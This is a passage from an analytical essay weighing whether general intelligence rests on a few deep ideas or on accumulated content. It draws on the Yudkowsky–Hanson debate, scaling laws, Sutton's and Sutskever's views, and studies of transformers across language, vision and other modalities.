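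The same evidence can be read as support for the opposite view, that intelligence rests on a few insights. In 2011, Yudkowsky described a team that finds the key insights and builds an AI, which then absorbs a lot of information from the Internet very quickly because it can understand the material on its own. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality, "definitely not one" and probably not a hundred. If a simple learner can take in much of what people have written, then content is easy to get once the right learner exists. Cyc's staff spent decades entering by hand a small part of the knowledge that a training run now extracts from web pages.

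Yudkowsky's imagined AI, however, would understand before it started reading, whereas a language model gets whatever understanding it has from reading. Pretraining lets a model acquire content with little human labour, but it takes a lot of data and computing power.

People who think Yudkowsky was right judge complexity by the short pseudocode for the network design and its basic training method, while people who think Hanson was right judge it by the finished system, which has billions of learned numbers that nobody can summarise. Both are accurate descriptions, so whether capability has grown without complexity depends on which one we measure, and the success of pretraining does not settle the dispute. A new idea about learning that gave a model the same breadth from a thousandth of the text would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky.

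### Hanson and LeCun on current systems

Hanson made a small concession in *Foom Update* (2022). He described recent models as relatively simple architectures and basic algorithms applied to very large datasets, with impressive results on a wide range of tasks. He accepted that they suggest "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, quotes another piece in which he doubts that there is a "lumpy conceptual essence" to being better. In *Foom Update*, he also wrote that the best systems were not much better than their closest rivals. This is evidence against one team pulling far ahead, but weak evidence about how many ideas intelligence rests on, because teams that all use the same published idea would also end up close together.

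In *AI Risk Again*, written after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson mentioned the claim that models trained to predict the next token will match or exceed human performance, given enough data and hardware. He did not say whether he believed it, but replied that such a model would still need great skill at designing and testing new architectures before it could even try to improve itself explosively. In a later post, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he uses GPT in the economists' sense of a general purpose technology, such as steam or electricity. Businesses took decades to reorganise around those inventions, and he expects the same with language models. Hanson was an AI researcher until 1993, and he says in the post that he is not following the technical details as closely this time. These posts mostly defend his forecasts about sudden takeovers and economic growth, and do not settle whether a simple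 learner trained on human text counts for or against his account of minds.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2025 and 2026 that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that people think of themselves as general because they cannot imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve. If he is right, human success in many fields is weaker evidence for a general core than Yudkowsky and Byrnes suppose. But a mind that can handle only a narrow range of problems could still have been built on a few ideas. LeCun himself is looking for a better learning architecture, one that learns to predict how the world will change, and his view of what current systems lack is closer to Byrnes's than to Hanson's.

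## The case that one simple method and scale are enough

Advocates of scaling think an adequate learning method already exists. LeCun is looking for a better one, and Hanson doubts that any single method matters much.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. A researcher has roughly the same amount of computing power throughout a typical project, so the quickest way to get better results is to build in what experts know. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and before long a method that can use much more of it overtakes the one built on expert knowledge. Expert knowledge also tends to complicate a program, making it less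 able to benefit from extra computing power.

Chess is the first example in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and simple shapes.

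Sutton chose these cases, and the winning methods still had some knowledge built in. The vision networks used convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This assumes that a cat looks the same on the left of a picture as on the right, which is knowledge about images, though very general. Sutton was also comparing only two kinds of method, and one kind can win every comparison and still fall short of general intelligence.

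### Why predicting text might be enough

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen made the larger claim in response to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its design was already old by the standards of the field. It could often learn new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had designed it to do so.

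Branwen's *strong scaling hypothesis* is that researchers need only find an architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly and keep enlarging. As they train bigger networks on more varied data, sophisticated abilities will appear because those abilities are the easiest way to do well on all that data. He attributes a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent an algorithm for each of the brain's modules before scaling it up. The weaker version requires more ideas, most of which are still missing.

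Branwen's case for the strong version starts with what a model learns first. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Branwen puts human performance near 0.7, though he also quotes Claude Shannon's classic estimate of 0.6 to 1.3. Once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, most of its remaining errors involve facts, causes and reasoning.

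One of Branwen's examples is a model that expects ice cream to melt in a freezer. This invented passage makes the same point:

*Leo scooped the melted ice cream back into its tub and put it in the freezer. By morning it was …*

Suppose one model has learned only which words tend to occur together. "Ice cream" often appears near "melted" and "delicious", so the model gives "solid" a probability of 0.05, and its loss on that word is 3.0 (using natural logarithms, as in the earlier examples). A second model has learned what freezers do and gives "solid" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. If we add *The power failed soon after he went to bed* before the last sentence, a model that has only linked "freezer" with "solid" will be wrong. To do well on both versions, a model has to combine the power cut, the freezer's need for electricity and the hours until morning.

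This understanding barely lowers the average loss. If "solid" is one token in a thousand, predicting it correctly lowers the loss per token by only 0.003. Branwen therefore thinks the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, because they require most of what people call intelligence.

A model could also memorise the answers. Branwen accepts that networks do this first, because memorising is easier than learning a procedure. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and 81 million for four-digit numbers. With enough examples, the general method takes less space than memorising the answers.

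This argument shows what a nearly perfect predictor would need, but not that training will produce one. Branwen acknowledged this, noting that the necessary text might not exist, progress might level off, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He found the argument unconvincing by itself and changed his mind because of what happened when models grew.

### The curves that persuaded people

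Kaplan and colleagues published their loss curves four months before GPT-3. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The curves showed no sign of flattening at the top of the range. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and models that predicted web text better also predicted books and Wikipedia better. A later blog post, *the scaling inconsistency*, describes a follow-up study that found the same pattern when transformers learned from images and mathematical problems, which suggests the pattern isn't specific to language.

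At about 9 × 10²³ operations, the formulas contradicted each other, because they predicted a lower loss than the recommended amount of data could support. Kaplan and colleagues, who could place this point only to within a factor of ten, guessed that it might be where a model had learned everything reliable that it could learn from text. GPT-3 used about a third as much computation and, by Branwen's reading, stayed on the curve. The contradiction arose because their recipe added data too slowly, an error that the Chinchilla study later corrected. The point is therefore a poor guide to any real limit.

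A more serious weakness is that the curves predict loss, not abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. Branwen said he didn't know what a further drop in loss would bring. He estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one based on natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. The correction partly helps his argument, because the new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss than he had estimated, but it also shows how loosely loss and abilities were connected.

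Sceptics accepted the scaling curves but doubted that much would come of them. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a LessWrong post, agreed that more computing power and data would lower the loss without new conceptual advances, but its author expected the models to produce text that merely sounded like abstract reasoning. That forecast has held up badly in mathematics, where AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But developers had by then added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the result doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

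### A third position in a two-sided debate

Advocates of scaling agree with Yudkowsky that the necessary ideas are few, and with Hanson that most capability comes from computing power and data. Sutton combines the two positions in one passage of his essay. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", as Hanson might, and concludes that programmers should build in only the general methods that can discover those contents, which is closer to Yudkowsky.

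GPT-3 therefore doesn't clearly favor either Yudkowsky or Hanson. Kokotajlo counted it for Yudkowsky because of its simple design. Someone else could count it for Hanson because its improvement over GPT-2 came mainly from more computing power and data. Both men also had reason to be surprised. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2011 that AI needed about ten more large insights, but GPT-3 was mostly a bigger GPT-2. Hanson expected broad competence to require many small innovations, but GPT-3 gained a great deal of breadth with few. A third group, the advocates of scaling, had predicted large gains from enlarging a known design.

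GPT-3's success supports the claim that a known method could be taken much further, but it is weaker evidence on whether that method is enough to produce intelligence.

### If the algorithm is already here

Whether AI progress will be sudden or gradual depends partly on whether researchers have already found the necessary ideas. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains this under the heading "One algorithm" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). If intelligence is simple, people might discover it in a few steps or even one, and each step could bring enormous progress. Progress might therefore jump when someone finds a crucial algorithm that is still missing. If researchers already have that algorithm, they probably just need enough hardware to run it, which would normally mean gradual progress.

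AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, finds the argument for a jump weak. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain, and it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years in the history of technology. People have invented many simple things, and few caused jumps that large. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than complicated ones, any one of them is still unlikely to cause one. Someone could reply that intelligence is much simpler than those inventions, but they would need a strong reason to believe it.

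This is a good objection to expecting a jump, but not to the view that intelligence rests on a few ideas, since a single idea can also bring gradual gains. AI Impacts says it would find the argument for a jump compelling if it had strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and learned that very simple innovations do tend to cause jumps. The transformer is evidence only for the first condition, because if a successful learner can be described briefly, it is more plausible that intelligence can be too.

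Branwen and AI Impacts also disagree about hardware. AI Impacts argues that if adding hardware were a cheap way to get much better AI, developers would already be using huge amounts of it. Branwen thinks they left this opportunity unused for years. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train by the estimate he cites, and he believed richer laboratories could have built it but lacked the conviction to try. If he was right, a large gain that requires no new idea can go unused for years, and it may look like a breakthrough when someone pays for it.

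### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people took language models as the best example yet of the bitter lesson, but Sutton has mixed feelings about this. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models exploit massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

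Sutton thinks a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. A squirrel that jumps for a branch finds out whether it judged the distance correctly, and it can adjust. A language model in ordinary use gets no such correction, and its parameters don't change. He also thinks it lacks a real goal, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. As an alternative, he describes an agent that acts, observes the results and continually updates its behaviour and its model of the world.

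In the freezer passage, predicting text is almost the same as predicting events, because people usually write that freezers freeze things. The difference matters more for a new employee's first week, because nobody has written down what will happen. Sutton says the world is too big to teach an agent everything in advance.

Patel defended language models on behalf of the researchers who build them. He argued that an untrained program would almost never produce a correct proof by chance, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. A model that has imitated human mathematicians gets some proofs right and can improve from there. On this view, human knowledge is a starting point, and most future computing power will go into learning from experience. Patel cited the Olympiad results as evidence that this works. Sutton replied that mathematics mostly involves working out consequences,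 whereas facts about the physical world must be learned by observation. He agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to those who rely on more scalable methods.

AlphaGo Zero fits Sutton's account, but every game of Go ends with a clear result, unlike most office or laboratory work. Patel's argument about getting started is therefore strongest in domains where experience is slow or expensive to gather.

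Sutton still favours simple methods. He told Patel that search and learning had "just totally won" the old argument against hand-coded knowledge, though he described the bitter lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next. He thinks AI still lacks an automatic way to make learning in one situation help in others. He said that when current networks generalise well, it is because researchers have adjusted them until they do. If so, some of the success that people credit to scale came from many small human improvements, as Hanson would expect.

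### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever's change of emphasis is more striking because he helped start the push for scale. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he was one of the people Branwen credited with believing in scaling when most of the field did not. In November 2025, while running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that the years from about 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling" and that AI was returning to an age of research, with bigger computers. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. But text for pretraining is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

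Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Models resemble the first student because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He said companies have whole teams producing new reinforcement learning tasks, often inspired by the benchmarks they want to do well on. That looks like the steady accumulation of content that Hanson described, even though the learning method is general.

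Three days after the interview, Sutskever corrected news reports that he thought scaling was over, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but said that "something important" would still be missing. He has hinted that a specific principle of machine learning would supply it, but declined to describe the principle. His company has less computing power than its largest rivals and has raised $3 billion for research, so he has a commercial reason to hold this view, just as companies with enormous data centres have a reason to hold the opposite one.

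Sutton and Sutskever still expect a small number of general ideas to explain intelligence, so neither has moved to the content view. But both now think at least one of those ideas is missing or unused. That puts them closer to Byrnes, although Sutskever thinks current methods will keep improving.

Defenders of scaling can answer that they never meant pretraining alone. In 2020, Branwen imagined transformers a hundred times larger than GPT-3, trained on text, video and robotics data, at the centre of an agent that would learn and plan across thousands of tasks such as coding. According to a note added to his essay in October 2025, this is roughly what happened. The prediction was impressive, but it included reinforcement learning and planning as well as size. Sutskever said that with such changes, it becomes unclear whether a new way of training counts as scaling or just as another use of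 computing power. If every useful new method counts as scaling, no result could show that an idea had been missing.

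## What each view predicts

Like the scaling view, the other two can be stretched to fit any result. Believers in a missing idea can attribute every success to imitation, and believers in content can count whatever a model has learned as content. To test the views, people have to say beforehand what each one predicts. Hanson and his readers began to do this in October 2017, a few months after the transformer paper and more than two years before GPT-3.

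### Tests proposed in 2017

In his reply to Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson said the best evidence on whether strong, broad systems need to be complex is the complexity of actual ones. He thought the human brain was arguably one such system. He suggested that, until engineers build others, we look at the strongest and broadest programs available, even if they are far below human level.

One reader wanted to see years of rising capability without rising complexity before siding with Yudkowsky. They said a confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform would also push them towards his view, but neuroscientists have not reached one. Another commenter explained how to tell a trend towards simpler systems from a run of easy applications. In a real trend, researchers adjust some part of their systems by hand until someone finds a way for the system to learn that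 part, and then the same happens to the next part they adjust. Without this, capability should grow as it does in ordinary software, where programmers add subsystems and handle more and more special cases.

Both tests need a measure of complexity. One suggestion in the discussion was the size of the compiled program plus an amount for its training data. If the data didn't count, a programmer could make any software look simple by calling its interpreter (a program that runs other programs) the system and everything else data. Simple, easily obtained data would add less to the total, and games that a program plays against itself would add the least. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero is simple, but a language model that needs trillions of tokens of human writing is not, even though its code is short.

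### The predictions side by side

The predictions in this table are inferred from the writings of each view's proponents, some of whom would word them differently. The last column marks the rows where two views predict the same thing about current systems.

| | Scaling view | Missing-insight version | Content view | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of one architecture | One design works in nearly every field with little change | It works where people have supplied examples or checks, and fails at real novelty | It works in a new field only after developers add data and methods for that field | None |
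| Performance of rival architectures | Any design that people can keep enlarging does about as well | Current rivals reach the same ceiling, and a design with the missing idea would beat them all | Rivals trained on the same data do about as well | Scaling and content |
| Number of later improvements | Few general ones, since size and data bring most of the gains | Many small ones, which make up for the missing idea | Many small ones, which bring much of the gain | Missing-insight and content |
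| Correlation of abilities | Strong across all tasks | Strong among tasks that people have written about, but invention lags behind | Weak among models with similar training budgets | Scaling and missing-insight, on familiar tasks |
| Uneven profiles | Gaps shrink as models grow | Gaps remain until someone finds the idea | Gaps remain until developers fill them one by one | Missing-insight and content |
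| Dependence on data | Models need a lot of data, but skills carry over to fields where there is little | Heavy now, and much lighter once someone finds the idea | Heavy, whatever the design | Missing-insight and content |
| Pace of gains | Steady while budgets grow | Slower as imitation nears its ceiling, then perhaps a jump | Steady as improvements accumulate | Scaling and content |

The missing-insight version and the content view make the same predictions in three rows of the table. If current models are uneven and need a lot of data, that counts against the scaling view, but it cannot show whether an insight is missing or no such insight exists. The two views differ on what would fix these weaknesses. On the content view, adding data about contract law should improve a model's contract law and little else. If an insight is missing, one change to how models learn should close many gaps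 at once, including gaps in fields for which nobody collected new data.

In the row on rival architectures, the scaling view's prediction depends on which ideas its supporters consider deep. Someone who thinks attention is one of them should expect designs without it to fall behind. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is not tied to one design, so he could accept several equally good ones. If rivals match the transformer, its design is less special than it looked, but the general case for scale is no weaker.

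Correlations between abilities can also mislead. A company with a larger budget usually buys more computing power and more data for every field, so its models would improve at law, chemistry and poetry together even if these skills had nothing in common. For this reason, the content view's prediction concerns models with similar training budgets. The row on pace is the weakest of the seven, because the number of ideas does not determine the speed of progress.

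### A worked example with invented numbers

We can use Bayes' rule to combine observations that favor different views. We multiply each view's starting probability by the probability of what happened if that view is true, then divide each result by the total so that the three add up to one. The probabilities below are invented to show the method and are not estimates of how likely the views are.

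| | Scaling | Missing-insight | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that one architecture covers four domains, if the view is right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability after seeing this | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Chance of uneven, data-bound skills, if the view is right | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Probability after seeing both | 38% | 37% | 25% |

In the first step, multiplying by 1/3 gives 0.300, 0.167 and 0.100, which add up to 0.567. The scaling view's 0.300 is 53 percent of that total. Only the ratios between the views affect the result. Breadth is three times as likely on the scaling view as on the content view, so the odds between them move from 1:1 to 3:1. Uneven skills are half as likely on the scaling view as on the content view, which lowers the odds to 1.5:1. The first observation alone clearly favours the scaling view, but after both, it and the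 missing-insight version are equally likely.

The method assumes that each observation adds new information. But text from the web contains a lot of code and mathematics, so a model that has learned to predict it will probably handle some of both on any of the three views. The probability used for code should therefore be the chance of success at code *given* success at language. If that is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 for the three views, success at code raises the scaling view only from 53 to 55 percent. Treating language, code, vision and mathematics as four independent successes, and using 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 as the probabilities for each, would raise the scaling view to 90 percent and lower the content view to 1 percent.

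Double counting can hurt the scaling view just as easily. A model may do badly at a task because its training data contained few examples of it. An observer might record this one fact twice, as an uneven profile and as dependence on data. Using 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 twice would lower the scaling view to 25 percent and put the missing-insight version first with 42 percent.

Leaving observations out also distorts the result. Someone defending Hanson's position in the 2017 discussion compared AlphaGo Zero to a large terrorist attack. The attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but every day without one is slight evidence that they are not. Someone who updates only on the attacks will become too alarmed. Likewise, someone who updates on each new simple, general method should also update on the years when nobody found one.

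The largest source of error is probably the choice of probabilities. The content view's 0.3 could be an average over two different claims. Suppose that broad success had a probability of 0.1 if people must write the content in by hand, as Lenat's team did for Cyc, and 0.5 if a program can extract it from text. If both claims seemed equally likely beforehand, the average is 0.3. Broad success then reduces the hand-written version's share of the content view's probability from a half to a sixth. The extraction version stays as likely relative to the missing-insight version as it was before, because broad success had a probability of 0.5 under both. So the content view's fall from 33 to 18 percent comes mostly from the claim that people must write the content in by hand, which many of the view's defenders no longer make.

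The LessWrong post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes a common story that the behaviour of language models and the smoothness of scaling are evidence against Yudkowsky's models of AI. The post's title also applies to the example here. Multiplying the probabilities is easy, but it is hard to decide how likely a view made an event that nobody had in mind when they stated the view.

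### A scorecard for Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2023 another LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored the predictions in the book of the two men's debate. It stuck to one long document to avoid cherry-picking forecasts, and included only claims on which strong evidence had since arrived. The winner on each claim was the man whose view made the evidence less surprising. The table states each prediction as Yudkowsky's position.

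| Prediction | Verdict in 2023 | How commenters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | One thought it deserved more weight, because Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that deep learning could not work |
| AI will come before whole-brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little | |
| AI systems will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers mostly train new models from scratch and reuse little |
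| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | One suspected that the post had misunderstood Yudkowsky's claim |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | The transformer paper would have helped researchers in 2008 more than modern chips would |
| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Unclear, perhaps Hanson by a fraction | One called it for Hanson, because the most useful systems imitate people |
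| A few insights separate today's AI from human level | Depends on the meaning | One saw GPT-4 mainly as GPT-3 with more computing power |

Overall, the author thought Hanson had done "a little better", but could see arguments for anything from a tie to a large win for him. The item on computing power was a major reason for his lead. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Anyone who believed him would have been very surprised by the 2010s, when the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. One commenter partly defended Yudkowsky, arguing that an ordinary laptop can run a good language model once someone else has trained it. Someone replied that models small enough for a laptop are much weaker than the best ones, and that a laptop cannot train them.

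The item about insights is the closest to the question of how many deep ideas intelligence needs, and the author could score it for either man. Hanson was right if the item concerns the work required, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. If it concerns the simplicity of the result, Yudkowsky was right. The two can differ, as the author showed with rockets, which rest on a few principles but are complicated machines. The reader's test from 2017 has the same problem, because AI systems could stay simple while researchers needed a great many discoveries to find each design.

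A commenter who disagreed about GPT-4 bet that within two or three years someone would match its performance and efficiency with extremely simple code, and that at most two concrete insights would separate that system from GPT-3. Another commenter set up a prediction market on the claim. A forecast like this is a better test than arguing about who was right in 2008, although people would still have to agree on what counts as a concrete insight.

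Yudkowsky has scored the debate very differently. In a later discussion quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he said that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued. He remembered telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a part of the brain for designing cars. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports searching the debate volume for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" without finding this argument, and concludes that Yudkowsky probably never clearly predicted that simple architectures would generalise. In 2017 he counted AlphaGo's rapid progress in favour of his side, but admitted that he had not predicted it and had lost money betting against it.

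Hanson's record has a similar problem. During the debate he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models don't fully refute this, but they would have badly surprised someone who believed it. A reviewer of the scorecard compared predictions like these to astrology, arguing that a prediction may not have been a forecast at all if, after its time has passed, people still seriously disagree about whether it came true.

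Much of the scorecard also concerns how far a single team could pull ahead, which depends partly on whether AI systems can share what they learn and whether one project's improvements help another. Those items provide little evidence about how many ideas intelligence needs. The item on computing power is more relevant, but it compares only Hanson and Yudkowsky. Advocates of scaling also expected computing power to matter enormously, so Hanson's win there is evidence against what Yudkowsky believed in 2008, but it doesn't favour the content view over the scaling view.

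## Does one architecture cover language, code, vision and mathematics?

The scaling view and the content view disagree about how much developers must add before one network design works in a new domain. The main evidence is the spread of the transformer since 2017, but the claim that it "covers" several domains can mean three things. The weakest is that researchers can use the same design in every domain but train a separate model for each. A stronger meaning is that they can train a single model, with one set of parameters (also called weights), for several domains. The strongest is that training in one domain makes the model better in another, as we would expect if both draw on a common ability.

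### How the transformer left language

Before 2017, researchers mostly used convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for text and speech. Early attempts to combine these domains kept some of this division. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes MultiModel, a 2017 system that learned eight speech, image and text tasks together. MultiModel used a separate network, called an encoder, to turn each kind of raw input into lists of numbers.

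By 2020 the transformer was the standard design for language, but convolutional networks still led in vision. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied an almost unchanged transformer to images. The obstacle was cost, because attention compares every token with every other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so using each pixel as a token would take about 2.5 billion comparisons per attention head. They cut the image into square patches instead. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the number of tokens is

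(224 × 224) / (16 × 16) = 14 × 14 = 196

and the comparisons fall to about 38,000. Each patch holds 768 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at its 256 pixels. A learned matrix turns these numbers into an embedding, and the program adds a second learned list for the patch's position. From there the network treats patches as it would treat words.

A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas the Vision Transformer has to learn even which patches of an image are neighbours. After training on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million images, the largest version classified 88.55 percent of test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. The best convolutional network scored nearly the same, 88.5 percent, but needed about five times as much processor time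 to train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedules and other choices also affect processor time.

This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since the method with less built-in knowledge of images did worse with little data and at least as well with a lot. It also fits part of Hanson's view, because the transformer made up for the missing assumption with far more examples. Transformers quickly spread to other fields. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) cites transformer-based models for language, images, proteins and the behaviour of simulated agents.

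### The same design, trained separately

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest test of one design across domains. The researchers trained GPT-style transformers with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters separately on text, code, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech and written descriptions of molecules. They judged whether two datasets were different modalities by how well a model trained on one could predict the other. By this measure, code and ordinary text were distinct.

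One design could learn all seven, but size helped much more in some than in others. In the fitted formulas, increasing the number of parameters tenfold removes about 57 percent of the size-related part of the loss for code, 34 percent for text and 26 percent for images. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that the task and the data mainly determine how fast loss falls, and that the architecture mainly determines where it starts.

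The claim that one design can learn many kinds of data is the weakest of the three, and it was partly true before transformers. Reed and colleagues point out that AI researchers had commonly used one network design for many games and trained new parameters for each. Reusing a design this way shows that the design is general, but not that anything the model learns is general.

### One model for several domains

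Gato, which Reed and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, used a single set of 1.2 billion parameters for 604 tasks, including chatting, captioning images, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The program turned everything into one long sequence. It represented text as whole numbers from 0 to 31,999 and sorted measurements, such as the force at a robot's joint, into 1,024 separately numbered bins. The transformer predicted the next number, which the program converted back into a word, a button press or a movement.

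Gato showed that one model could hold many skills, getting at least halfway from random behaviour to an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. But the experts were mostly specialised programs, and Gato learned by imitating records of their play. The same design trained on Atari alone beat the average human on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato would do better, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from having its tasks share one framework.

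Later systems narrowed that gap. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built on a model already trained on text and images. After further training, the agent matched or outperformed specialised systems on many tasks. It succeeded in 83 percent of its attempts to fetch objects in simulated rooms it had not seen.

For text and images, researchers have compared joint and separate training more carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on text and images from the start. Some had a dedicated image encoder, and others had only a single matrix that converted image patches into embeddings. The two designs did about equally well for the same computation, though the simpler one did slightly better at small sizes. Loss fell with computation at nearly the same rate as for GPT-3, with an exponent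 of 0.049 against 0.048. The models took in images but produced only text, so the study did not test whether the simpler design could also produce images.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models to both predict text and generate images. They measured text prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. At about 10²¹ operations, their joint model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model, and scored slightly better than an image-only model on image quality. One model can therefore learn both tasks without clearly getting worse at either.

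Text and images don't share all of the "one set of weights", though. In Tong and colleagues' standard model, they share the attention steps but have separate feed-forward networks. The model has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion for any one token. If the two feed-forward portions are equal, 0.8 billion parameters serve only text, 0.8 billion serve only images and 0.7 billion serve both, so more than half of the parameters used for a text token are never used for images.

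Many recent models learn during training how much to process different kinds of data separately. In a *mixture of experts*, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts per layer, 16 of which processed each token. Most experts specialised in text, although later layers had more that handled images or both. The model used nearly the same experts to describe images as to generate them, which suggests that it represented images in a common way for both tasks.

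### Does training in one domain help another?

Lu and colleagues made the most dramatic claim that one architecture can handle many kinds of data. They took GPT-2, which had learned only from text, and froze its attention and feed-forward networks. They trained only the input and output layers and a few other small parts, about 0.086 percent of the parameters, on new kinds of data. The frozen model correctly classified 72.1 percent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 70.3 percent for a transformer trained fully on them. It also did better at recognising families of protein shapes, with 12.7 percent against 9 percent. Learning language seemed to have produced a general-purpose way of computing.

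The comparison was unfair to full training. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that Lu and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on nearly all their tasks. That rate was just below the point where training of the full model broke down. Rothermel and colleagues tried a wide range of rates on four of the tasks, and full training did better on all four. On CIFAR-10, the frozen model reached 66.3 percent accuracy, while a transformer trained from random values reached 77.8 percent. Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the protein test, because the published code did not support it.

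Rothermel and colleagues still found a smaller effect when they let every parameter change. Starting from GPT-2 raised accuracy from 62.0 to 67.8 percent on a harder test, which presents each photograph as a sequence of 1,024 grey pixels. Text and grey pixels have almost no subject matter in common, so this is unusually good evidence that something general carries over. But part of the gain may simply come from better starting values, and there was no gain on ordinary CIFAR-10 or on a test of nested list operations.

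**When joint training starts to help.** Aghajanyan and colleagues turned the question into a formula. They took seven pairs of modalities, trained models on an equal mixture of each pair, and fitted

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the total number of training tokens. C stands for what the two modalities can teach each other. The last two terms stand for their competition for limited parameters and data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that separate text and speech models have losses of 2.6 and 3.2, for an average of 2.9. If C is 0.10 and the competition terms add up to 0.15, the joint model's loss is 2.95, which is worse than training separately. In a larger model the competition terms might add up to only 0.04, and joint training would then beat the separate models of that size by 0.06.

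For speech and text, the formula predicted that the model needing the least compute to benefit from joint training would have about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. The team trained one with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate models. This tested the formula well beyond the sizes used to fit it, but on only one pair. In the formula, C stays fixed while competition shrinks towards zero, so it already assumes that any pair with a positive C will eventually benefit.

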